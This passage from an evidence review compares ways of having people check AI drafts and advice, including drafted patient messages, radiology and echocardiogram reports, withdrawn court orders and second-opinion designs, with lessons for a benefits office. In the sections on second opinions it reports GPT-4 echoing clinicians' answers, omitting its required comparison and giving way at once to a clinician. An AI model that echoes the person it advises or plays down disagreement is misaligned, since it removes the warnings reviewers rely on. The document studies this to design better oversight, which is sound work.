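In the Groningen logs, drafts seem mostly to have moved time from writing to reading. This weakens the usual argument for accepting some of this risk, which is that drafts save time. The physicians sent 919 replies over the 16 weeks, with the following median times in seconds.

| How the physician replied | Replies | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
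|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an empty page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, but kept almost none of it | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, and kept at least a tenth | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Physicians who made real use of a draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds longer before they started. Their replies took 153 seconds in total, against 157 for replies written from an empty page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The times don't add up because each is a separate median.) The headline adoption rate of 58% counts every reply that began with the draft, including 302 in which the physician then discarded nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of the model's text.

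The physicians chose when to use a draft, presumably when it suited the message, so the drafts may look more efficient than they would if everyone had to use them. Replies based on a draft were longer, though, at 54 words against 34, so patients may have got a fuller answer in the same time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the varied use of the drafts as a sign of safe use. But they measured only wording and time, which don't show whether a physician who kept most of a draft had checked it.

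Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds low adoption in live pilots, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In the Ohio State pilot, two of the six physicians dropped out early and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They told Lee's team that reviewing and editing drafts took more mental effort.

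Part of the extra work comes from drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff had more text to look at even when there was nothing to write.

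The largest collection of messages comes from Dartmouth, where Seegmiller and colleagues gathered 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians. They set nearly all of these aside for training models and tested the drafts on about 700 messages, of which the commercial models saw only 100, partly synthetic ones. For each message, they had a reply written by a clinician. A small language model compared the draft with that reply and counted the content that matched (*M*), the content the clinician would have to add (*A*) and the content the clinician would have to delete (*D*). The score combines precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, with recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. It works out as

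edit-F1 = 2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. The reduction is measured against deleting the whole draft (*M* + *D*) and then writing the whole reply (*M* + *A*), whereas a clinician starting from an empty page has nothing to delete. Drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model, contained about 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, and about 20% of the draft text was worth keeping. For a ten-sentence reply, the clinician would keep about four sentences, write six and delete 17. Deleting is quick, but finding the four sentences to keep may be slow. Seegmiller and colleagues did not time anyone, and Dartmouth describes measuring actual editing time as future work.

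A low score also doesn't prove that a draft is bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians differ about what to tell a patient, so even a competent colleague's draft would need heavy editing. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the Dartmouth team, reports that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, and guesses that drafting helps substantially only when the physician changes less than 30% of the content. The Groningen physicians who made real use of drafts typically kept 86% of the words but still saved no measurable time overall.

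### Drafted imaging reports

Drafting has worked better for medical images. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues followed radiologists at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago who used AI-generated drafts in 11,980 readings of real patients' X-rays (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). Documentation was 15.5% more efficient with the drafts, and radiologists who evaluated the reports found no change in clinical accuracy or text quality.

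In another hospital study, drafts improved the work of less experienced staff. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately, one with a draft and one without. Reports written with a draft averaged 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for the others. Because both radiologists saw the same patients, easier cases can't explain the gap. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports, so the hospital did not rely on the junior's approval alone.

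The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, presented in November 2026, tested AI-drafted reports on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. Cardiologists often finalise a preliminary report prepared by someone else, usually the sonographer who took the scan. In the trial, an AI system prepared some of these reports. The cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of those prepared by people (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*). They could not tell which drafts were the AI's (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*). The similar rates therefore can't be the result of cardiologists going easier on one source because of its reputation.

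A change rate of about half also makes wholesale rubber-stamping unlikely, although changing one of 15 measurements by a single grade was enough to count as a change. Cardiologists often disagree about such grades, so many of the changes may have been differences of opinion rather than corrections.

The time saved depends heavily on what the AI draft replaces. Cardiologists took 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, compared with an estimated 8.5 minutes to write a report from scratch. But Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist not involved in the trial, told Medical News Today that many cardiologists already work from a sonographer's draft. Cardiologists finalised AI drafts only eight seconds faster than sonographers' drafts (274 seconds against 282). A department without sonographers' drafts might save nearly half of its cardiologists' reporting time, while one that has them would save almost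 none, though it might free the sonographers for other work.

Tadwalkar also said that the AI's drafts were as good as the sonographers' but not as good as cardiologists'. The AI's drafts were better at assessing the heart's pumping function and worse at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve that may need replacing. An average over 15 measurements gives both kinds of error the same weight. The trial also had no independent measure of the right diagnosis, so if a draft understated a narrowed valve and the cardiologist accepted it, the trial would have recorded the draft as needing no change.

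### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast between messages and images comes from how researchers measured success. Biro and colleagues counted how many known errors got through. The echocardiogram trial counted changes, and the Northwestern study evaluated reports as a whole, so neither shows how often reviewers caught wrong drafts. Radiologists could miss errors introduced by the model and still be as accurate on average as before, if the drafts also prevented some of their own mistakes.

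The tasks differ too. An imaging model receives the scan, which is also the radiologist's main evidence. A model that answers a patient's message may have only a few facts from the record, while the answer depends on the rest of it or on a question nobody has asked yet. The radiologist has the scan open and is used to looking at it before signing. A physician has to leave the draft and search the record to check a drafted message with the same care.

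A missing item is easy to notice in an echocardiogram report because the report has a fixed list of things to assess, which a message lacks. Finally, a long, standardised report takes time to dictate, whereas a physician can type a 34-word reply in a minute and a half, so drafting the reply can save little time.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most, but the conditions suggest where a benefits office should expect drafting to work. A routine renewal, where the model has every document and the letter follows a fixed form, resembles an imaging report. A letter to a household whose circumstances have changed in a way the file only hints at is closer to the patient's message about nausea.

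### Two withdrawn court orders

The same arrangement can fail because nobody reviews the draft. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed, but his opinion misquoted earlier cases and misstated how some ended. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words the law did not contain.

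The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who released them that October. A law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although the judge did not allow it. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents in the case. Both drafts reached the public docket before going through the chambers' usual review.

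One missing step was the citation check, in which someone opens each cited case and compares it with the draft's description. Another was a comparison with the case file, which would have exposed the wrong names in Mississippi. In New Jersey, the intern also said nothing about using AI, so nobody had a particular reason to distrust the research. Wingate has since required a second law clerk to review every draft independently, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Neals replaced a spoken ban on AI with a written one.

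These cases are weak evidence of how well a judge catches errors in a draft, because the orders went out before the normal checks. They show that an organisation can't rely on everyone knowing that a text is still a draft. Software that blocks a document from going out until a named person has completed the required checks would have stopped both orders, and a benefits office could use the same kind of block for its letters.

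### Ways to change the draft

An office can keep the draft-then-approve workflow but change what the model writes or when. The evidence for most of these variants is limited, and much of it is indirect.

**Leaving the decision blank.** The model summarises the documents and prepares the letter, but the caseworker has to enter the award. This prevents an unexamined letter from going out with the model's figure in it, and gives the reviewer no number to anchor on. The rest of the draft can still suggest a decision, though. A summary that lists four reasons for refusal and none for approval effectively recommends refusal. None of the drafting studies above tested this variant. Seegmiller and colleagues propose something similar for matters on which clinicians disagree, where the software would remind the clinician to consider a topic, such as a backup plan if symptoms get worse, without writing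 the text. They have not tested that either.

**Linking each claim to its source.** If every figure in the letter links to the pay slip it came from, the reviewer can check it in seconds instead of searching the file. The drafting studies did not test this, but workers in the emissions experiment described earlier had the source tables, and they caught most mistyped digits but missed most errors that depended on the reporting rules. Links will therefore probably help most with copying errors. They don't reveal documents the model ignored, because nothing in the draft links to them. An office could partly fill that gap by also listing the documents the draft does not use, though this is untested too.

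The Groningen figures seem to favour shorter drafts. Among replies that made real use of a draft, the median total time was 117 seconds for the shortest quarter and 198 for the longest. But short replies probably go with simple questions, and would be quicker without a draft as well. Physicians spent 56 seconds reading before they started on a short draft and 55 before they started on a long one, although the long drafts had about three times as many words. They may have checked the long drafts while editing, or skimmed them.

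Shorter drafts can leave out more of what a clinician would say. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models on past replies, the share of the draft worth keeping rose from 7% to 15% in one set of messages, but the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered fell from 26% to 16%. The trained models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, no more than before training. A prompt that described the topics a good reply might cover raised this to 26%, and a training method aimed at those topics raised it to 29%. Telling the model what a complete answer includes therefore seems more promising than only telling it to be brief. These results concern the text of the drafts, and nobody has tested whether reviewers then catch more of what is missing.

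**The model can draft after the person has chosen the outcome.** The caseworker reads the file and enters "award $350", and the model then writes the letter. This saves the caseworker the typing, and the model can't anchor a decision that has already been made. The office saves no time on reading the file, but the Groningen times suggest that this loss may be small for short texts. Physicians who started from an empty page spent more time writing than they did before starting, and those who saw a draft took longer to begin. The office would save much less time on a complicated claim, where most of the work is reading.

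This variant is also untested in the studies of drafted messages, reports and orders. Its main danger is that the model will write a convincing justification for whatever the caseworker enters, including a mistake. If the right award is $412, a fluent letter justifying $350 makes the error harder for the household or a later reviewer to see. The office could reduce this risk by having the model list any facts in the file that conflict with the chosen award before it writes the letter.

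## The person decides first and the model gives a second opinion

An office can also have the caseworker decide the award before seeing the model's answer. The caseworker reads the file and enters an amount, such as $350, with the main reasons for it, and the software locks the entry. The software then shows the model's answer, say $412, with its reasons, and lists the differences between the two. For example, both may have used the same wages and rent, but only the model deducted childcare costs. The caseworker checks the childcare invoices, keeps or changes the $350, and enters a final answer, which the software stores beside the first.

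The argument for this order is that a recommendation should update a person's assessment rather than anchor it (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). A caseworker who has already worked through the pay slips can compare their own figure with the model's and recheck the case if the two differ. But people may also stick to their own figure when the model is right, so experiments need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

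### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses make doctors reconsider a quick diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 online workers. The workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some screens showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others each used one form of cognitive forcing, in which the worker had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

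| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, though workers still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. It made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that workers got about 67% of the other meals right with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing seems to have led workers to resist more of the bad suggestions but use fewer of the good ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment supports making people stop and think, but it does not show that having them answer first works better than the other designs.

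Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more mentally demanding. Workers who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction surveys are as poor a guide here as they were for drafted messages. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. Their share of completely correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while the share among everyone else rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

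Later work has tried forms of cognitive forcing that don't require a first answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed plans that generative AI had made for writing tasks. A design that directed them to the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to their mental load, but users thought a design based on "what if" questions was more helpful.

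### Physicians with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a language model. In the trial, 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The model was GPT-4 with a long prompt that told it to analyse each case and then compare its analysis with the clinician's. The 27 clinicians in the model-first group could see its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

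The response was meant to include a table of all the diagnoses under consideration, showing whether the clinician, the model or both had suggested each one, with a short critique. Clinicians could then discuss the case with the model. Two physicians scored the final answers without knowing which group they came from.

Clinicians averaged 85% with the model first, 82% with it second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The 75% is the average for the first answers of the clinicians who later got a second opinion, so those clinicians improved by about seven points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6). The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, with an interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 in favour of the model going first. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of about ten points, so it could have missed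 a smaller one that matters in practice.

The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16, on what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. This is the best evidence in the trial against deciding first, but it is less secure than the overall comparison because the researchers' test treated every case as independent, although each clinician contributed several. Clinicians who decided first also improved on these decisions, scoring 14.9 points higher after the second opinion than before it.

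Because these clinicians had recorded a first answer, Everett and colleagues could count how often the model's input helped or hurt. Scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). All but one of the drops were a single point out of four. They could not make the same count for the model-first group because nobody knows what those clinicians would have answered alone.

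Deciding first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raised the average for deciding first to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. The extra minute or so is a small addition to a task of more than ten minutes. Having a person read every file in full would take a benefits office more time than that, and both groups in the trial had to do so.

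The trial does not show which order catches more of a model's mistakes. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored nearly 90%. When a model is that much better than the people it advises, any arrangement that leads them to follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores.

### When the model repeats the person's answer

A second opinion is useful only if the model can disagree, and in this trial it often seemed to follow the clinician. Everett and colleagues checked whether the model's list of diagnoses contained all three that a clinician had proposed, using 29 cases in which the clinician answered first and 29 in which the model did. When the model had already seen the clinician's answers, its list contained all three in 48% of cases. For the model-first cases, the researchers compared the model's list with answers that clinicians in the other group had given to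 the same vignette, and it contained all three in only one case of 29 (3%). The model's next steps included all of the clinician's in 52% of clinician-first cases and 24% of model-first cases.

The prompt had told GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's. The researchers added this check after seeing the transcripts, and it covered only two vignettes, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but an office would still be relying on the model to ignore the clinician's analysis after receiving it.

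A model that repeats the person's answer removes the warnings that make a second opinion useful. Suppose caseworkers get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a model that hasn't seen their answers would disagree with 90 of those 100. If seeing the answers makes the model agree in half of those 90 cases, the caseworkers get warnings about only 45 errors and confident confirmation of the other 45.

The echo also makes the two groups of clinicians harder to compare, because they did not get the same advice. Those who decided first may have scored lower on the actionable decisions partly because the model's advice added less, not only because they were reluctant to change their minds.

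The remedy, as with sycophancy in general, is to have the model assess the claim before it sees the caseworker's answer. The software can run this assessment while the caseworker is still reading, so nobody has to wait. It brings the two answers together only after the caseworker has recorded theirs. This removes the cause of the model's echoing the caseworker, though Everett and colleagues did not test it.

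In 10% of the second-opinion cases, GPT-4 left out the joint analysis it was supposed to display. Ordinary software can reliably compare two amounts or two lists of deductions, so the model only has to explain the differences. The caseworker should see the model's original blind answer as well as that explanation, since a model that has read both answers may play down a disagreement. It may also do so in any discussion afterwards. One clinician told the model that a patient's temperature of 99.6°F was not a fever, and it agreed immediately. The clinician was right, but a model that tends to agree might give way just as quickly to a caseworker who is wrong.

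### When the advice is wrong

Schlicker and colleagues compared deciding before and after seeing advice from an AI that gradually failed. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students, and most of the others were doctors in specialist training. Half saw the AI's label before hearing each recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the label and could change their answer.

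The instructions described an AI that had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited the labels so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

In that last block, participants who saw the AI's label first classified 65% of the sounds correctly, compared with 52% for those who decided first. Every label was wrong and there were only two options, so these figures are also catch rates for the AI's errors. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The estimate of the gap is imprecise because each group had only 24 people and individuals varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported spread gives a 95% interval from two percentage points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The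 experiment is therefore stronger evidence that deciding first did not help than that it does harm.

The accuracy of these participants' unaided first answers stayed roughly level throughout, so they could still judge the sounds about as well as before. They went wrong by giving up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the system did. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly whether the system had changed.

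The AI in this experiment was a classifier that produced one word, not a language model. A caseworker who gets written reasons has more to check and more that could persuade them. Few offices will see an adviser go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The mismatched traces may also have confused participants as well as warning them. But the experiment rules out the idea that recording an answer is enough to make people stand by it.

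*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found that deciding first did protect people from misleading advice, and the advice it tested was much closer to what a language model would write. The experiment assigned 80 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to decide before seeing the advice, 80 to see the advice first, and 80 to work without AI. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted the advice, and Yan revised it so that half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

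When the advice was misleading, people who decided first had 1.91 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason as people who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if 40% of answers were right with the advice shown first, about 56% would be right when people decided first. When the advice was sound, people who decided first gave slightly fewer correct answers. This difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval also allows for a real loss. If 80% of answers were right with the advice shown first, as few as about 70% could be right when people decided first.

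The classroom and heart sound results may differ because participants had different evidence to draw on. In the classroom scenarios, the text contained the evidence against the bad advice, and participants had to choose a reason as well as an answer. Someone who has judged a heart sound to be normal has little evidence to cite when a supposedly 96% accurate system disagrees. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a benefits office should ask for the main facts behind the caseworker's figure as well as the figure itself.

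Two other medical studies favour deciding first. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate and were better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers, who had the physicians think aloud, attribute this to their reading the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasons.

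The difficulty of the case may matter too. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Deciding first led to useful reflection on cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on hard ones. According to the researchers, experts resist being contradicted after they have committed themselves because it threatens their professional identity.

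### The cost when the advice is right

Reluctance to change a first answer does the most damage when the model is usually right. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI image classifier. The eight who decided first changed their answers on only 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. Compared with the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The two groups took about the same time per image.

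*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Correct contradictions made up 21% of all cases and wrong ones 13%, so people passed up a correction in about 14% of all cases and abandoned a right answer in less than 3%. The AI gave only labels or probabilities, so a language model that gives reasons might persuade more people to change their answers.

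People don't always hold to their first answers so firmly. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted an image classifier's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements, and professors did so less often than junior doctors. Pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gave the system's estimates nearly as much weight as their own. But two weeks had passed since their first answers, so they may have felt less bound by them than a radiologist who had given one a minute before.

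Whether deciding first raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *b* be the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, on cases where the model is wrong, and *a* the loss on cases where it is right. With the model's error rate *e*, deciding first leads to more correct decisions if

*e* × *b* > (1 − *e*) × *a*

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, on the findings that radiologists usually agree about, participants who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Deciding first therefore gained 4 points (*b*) when the AI was wrong and lost 2 points (*a*) when it was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. These differences are small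 enough to be chance, so the exact threshold means little, but the calculation shows how people can resist bad advice better and still be less accurate overall.

If a benefits office's model is wrong on 8% of claims, caseworkers must gain 11.5 percentage points of accuracy on those claims to offset each point they lose on the claims it gets right. This assumes all errors matter equally. An office may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy on routine awards to avoid wrongly refusing a household, which is a reason to use second opinions for refusals rather than for every claim. The loss may also be smaller if the model's reasons help caseworkers recognise when it is right, as they seem to have helped the physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*.

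### What a recorded first answer secures

The surest benefit of deciding first is a record of what the person thought without the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 simulated consultations, some with an assistant based on GPT-4o that displayed its suggestions throughout. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first-choice diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where the suggestion was displayed and 40.4% where it was generated but hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Without a record of what the physician thought before seeing the suggestion, nobody could tell in any single consultation whether the physician had copied the mistake or would have made it anyway.

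The ear study could separate the two because clinicians had answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors after seeing it and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the original diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so at most 13 of the changes could have come from following contrary advice.

Deciding first may also preserve skill, because the caseworker keeps practising the whole judgment. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possible benefit but did not test it. Deciding first may reassure the people affected, too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, members of the public were wary of physicians who used AI for a diagnosis, but not of those who looked at its output only after reaching their own assessment. Participants' comments suggest that they saw this order as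 protection against over-reliance.

It is unclear how far that protection extends to experienced staff who use a language model. The trainee teachers were better at rejecting misleading advice when they had decided first, the participants judging heart sounds were not, and the Everett trial did not test this. Xu and colleagues studied practising physicians, but only about a quarter of them saw explanations from a language model, and a separate classifier made the diagnoses. Any benefit also depends on the person making a real judgment first. A caseworker who types a rough figure just to see the model's answer has skipped the work that was supposed to make bad advice easier to spot, and the office's record will wrongly show that figure as an unaided decision.

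## Person and model judge separately

When the model gives a second opinion, the caseworker who gave the first answer also settles any disagreement with the model. An office can give that job to someone else by using the model as an independent second reader. The caseworker and the model each work out the award separately, and software compares the results. If both awards are $412, the letter goes out. If the caseworker has $350 and the model has $412, the claim goes to an arbiter, such as a senior caseworker or a small panel.

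The caseworker never revises the $350, so it doesn't matter whether they would have held to it too firmly or given it up too easily. The model isn't shown the caseworker's figure, so it can't repeat it. The arbiter has no first answer to defend, but takes over the reviewer's role of seeing the model's output and deciding. If the caseworker's and the model's answers agree, nobody looks at the claim again.

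The office has to decide what counts as a disagreement. If any difference counts, the arbiter will spend time on one-dollar rounding errors, but if only differences over eligibility count, a household could lose $62 a month without anyone noticing. Some disputes can be settled by an automatic rule instead of an arbiter. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two such rules for choosing studies, one that keeps a study if either the person or the model selects it and one that requires both. The first rule loses fewer relevant studies, and the second lets in fewer irrelevant ones.

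### When both miss the same problem

Agreement is reassuring only if the two readers tend to miss different things. Let *p* be the share of problems the person misses, *q* the share the model misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. Then

share that both miss = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each reader misses 10% of problems independently, *r* is zero and both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, so both miss 5.5%. The second reader catches 45% of the problems the first one misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

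In a benefits office, several things can make a caseworker and a model more likely to make the same mistakes. If staff have long overlooked a certain deduction, a model trained on their past decisions will learn to overlook it, and so will new caseworkers who study those decisions. If an intake worker's notes list three people in a household of four, both the caseworker and the model may calculate the award for three. If both use a template with no field for childcare costs, neither has a reason to look for them. The office can reduce some of this overlap by giving the model the original documents instead of someone's summary.

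People and models have different weaknesses. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that if an AI found 95% of lung nodules and radiologists found 90%, the radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the AI missed. Two related models may catch fewer of each other's mistakes. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a conference that accepted less than a quarter of submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all 137. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) uses models from three companies and accepts a decision only when all three agree. This seems wise, although those models may still share much of their training material.

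Correlated misses are hard to notice because they reduce disagreement. In the 10% example, exactly one reader misses the problem in 18% of cases when the misses are independent, but in only 9% when the correlation is 0.5. An office with few disagreements may have two accurate readers or two that miss the same problems. To find out which, it has to re-examine a random sample of the claims they agreed on.

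### How much work reaches the arbiter

The arbiter's hours equal the number of disputed cases times the hours per dispute. Suppose 80 of 1,000 weekly claims contain a problem. The caseworker and the model each miss 10% of the problems and wrongly report one in 5% of the 920 sound claims. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 14 claims with a problem and 87 without one, or roughly 100 in all. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of arbitration a week. Most of those hours come from false alarms. If the caseworker and the model both cut their false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%, disputes would fall to about 50.

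Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the extra arbitration in British breast screening, where two people normally read every mammogram. Using past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, they kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with that of a Google image AI. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated the cases as they would in practice.

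At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. The other centre arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall for further tests, and its share rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Of the 8,732 cases that the specialists arbitrated in the whole study, 8,148 involved no cancer.

The AI still saved time because it halved the number of initial readings. Warren and colleagues estimate that it cut reading time by about 40%, counting each arbitration as five ordinary readings, though their published case counts give about 34% on that assumption. A benefits office with only one caseworker per claim has no second person to replace, so arbitration would add work that the office could justify only by the errors it prevents.

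### The trials in breast screening

The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI analyses images and writes no text. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they did not read independently of it.

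*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The count of readings comes from an earlier paper by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues.

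| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That meets the trial's standard for being no worse, but does not establish the improvement implied by the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases".

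MASAI tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An office that copied only the sorting, by sending claims with a high risk score to two caseworkers, might not get the same gain.

A trial in Stockholm came much closer to independent reading (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an image AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to the others' results. If any of the three found something abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with full access to the AI's findings and decided whether to recall the woman. Abnormal readings by the first radiologist or the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 from abnormal readings by either radiologist.

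All three readers together led to the detection of 269 cancers, and from that total we can work out how far their misses overlapped. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI had missed. The first radiologist caught 15 of those 23. The true overlap is larger, because the trial did not check for cancer in women whom all three readers had cleared.

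### Language models as second readers

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, already use independent double reading for text. Two people usually judge each paper against written criteria, and a third settles disagreements. The task resembles assessing a benefits claim, where the reader also compares documents with rules.

Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, added GPT-5 to two human readers for three orthopaedic reviews with a total of 251 papers. A senior researcher settled every disagreement. GPT-5 found 37 of the 39 eligible papers and wrongly accepted one. It disagreed with both people on seven papers. The senior researcher sided with GPT-5 on four of these, correcting mistakes that would have stood without the model.

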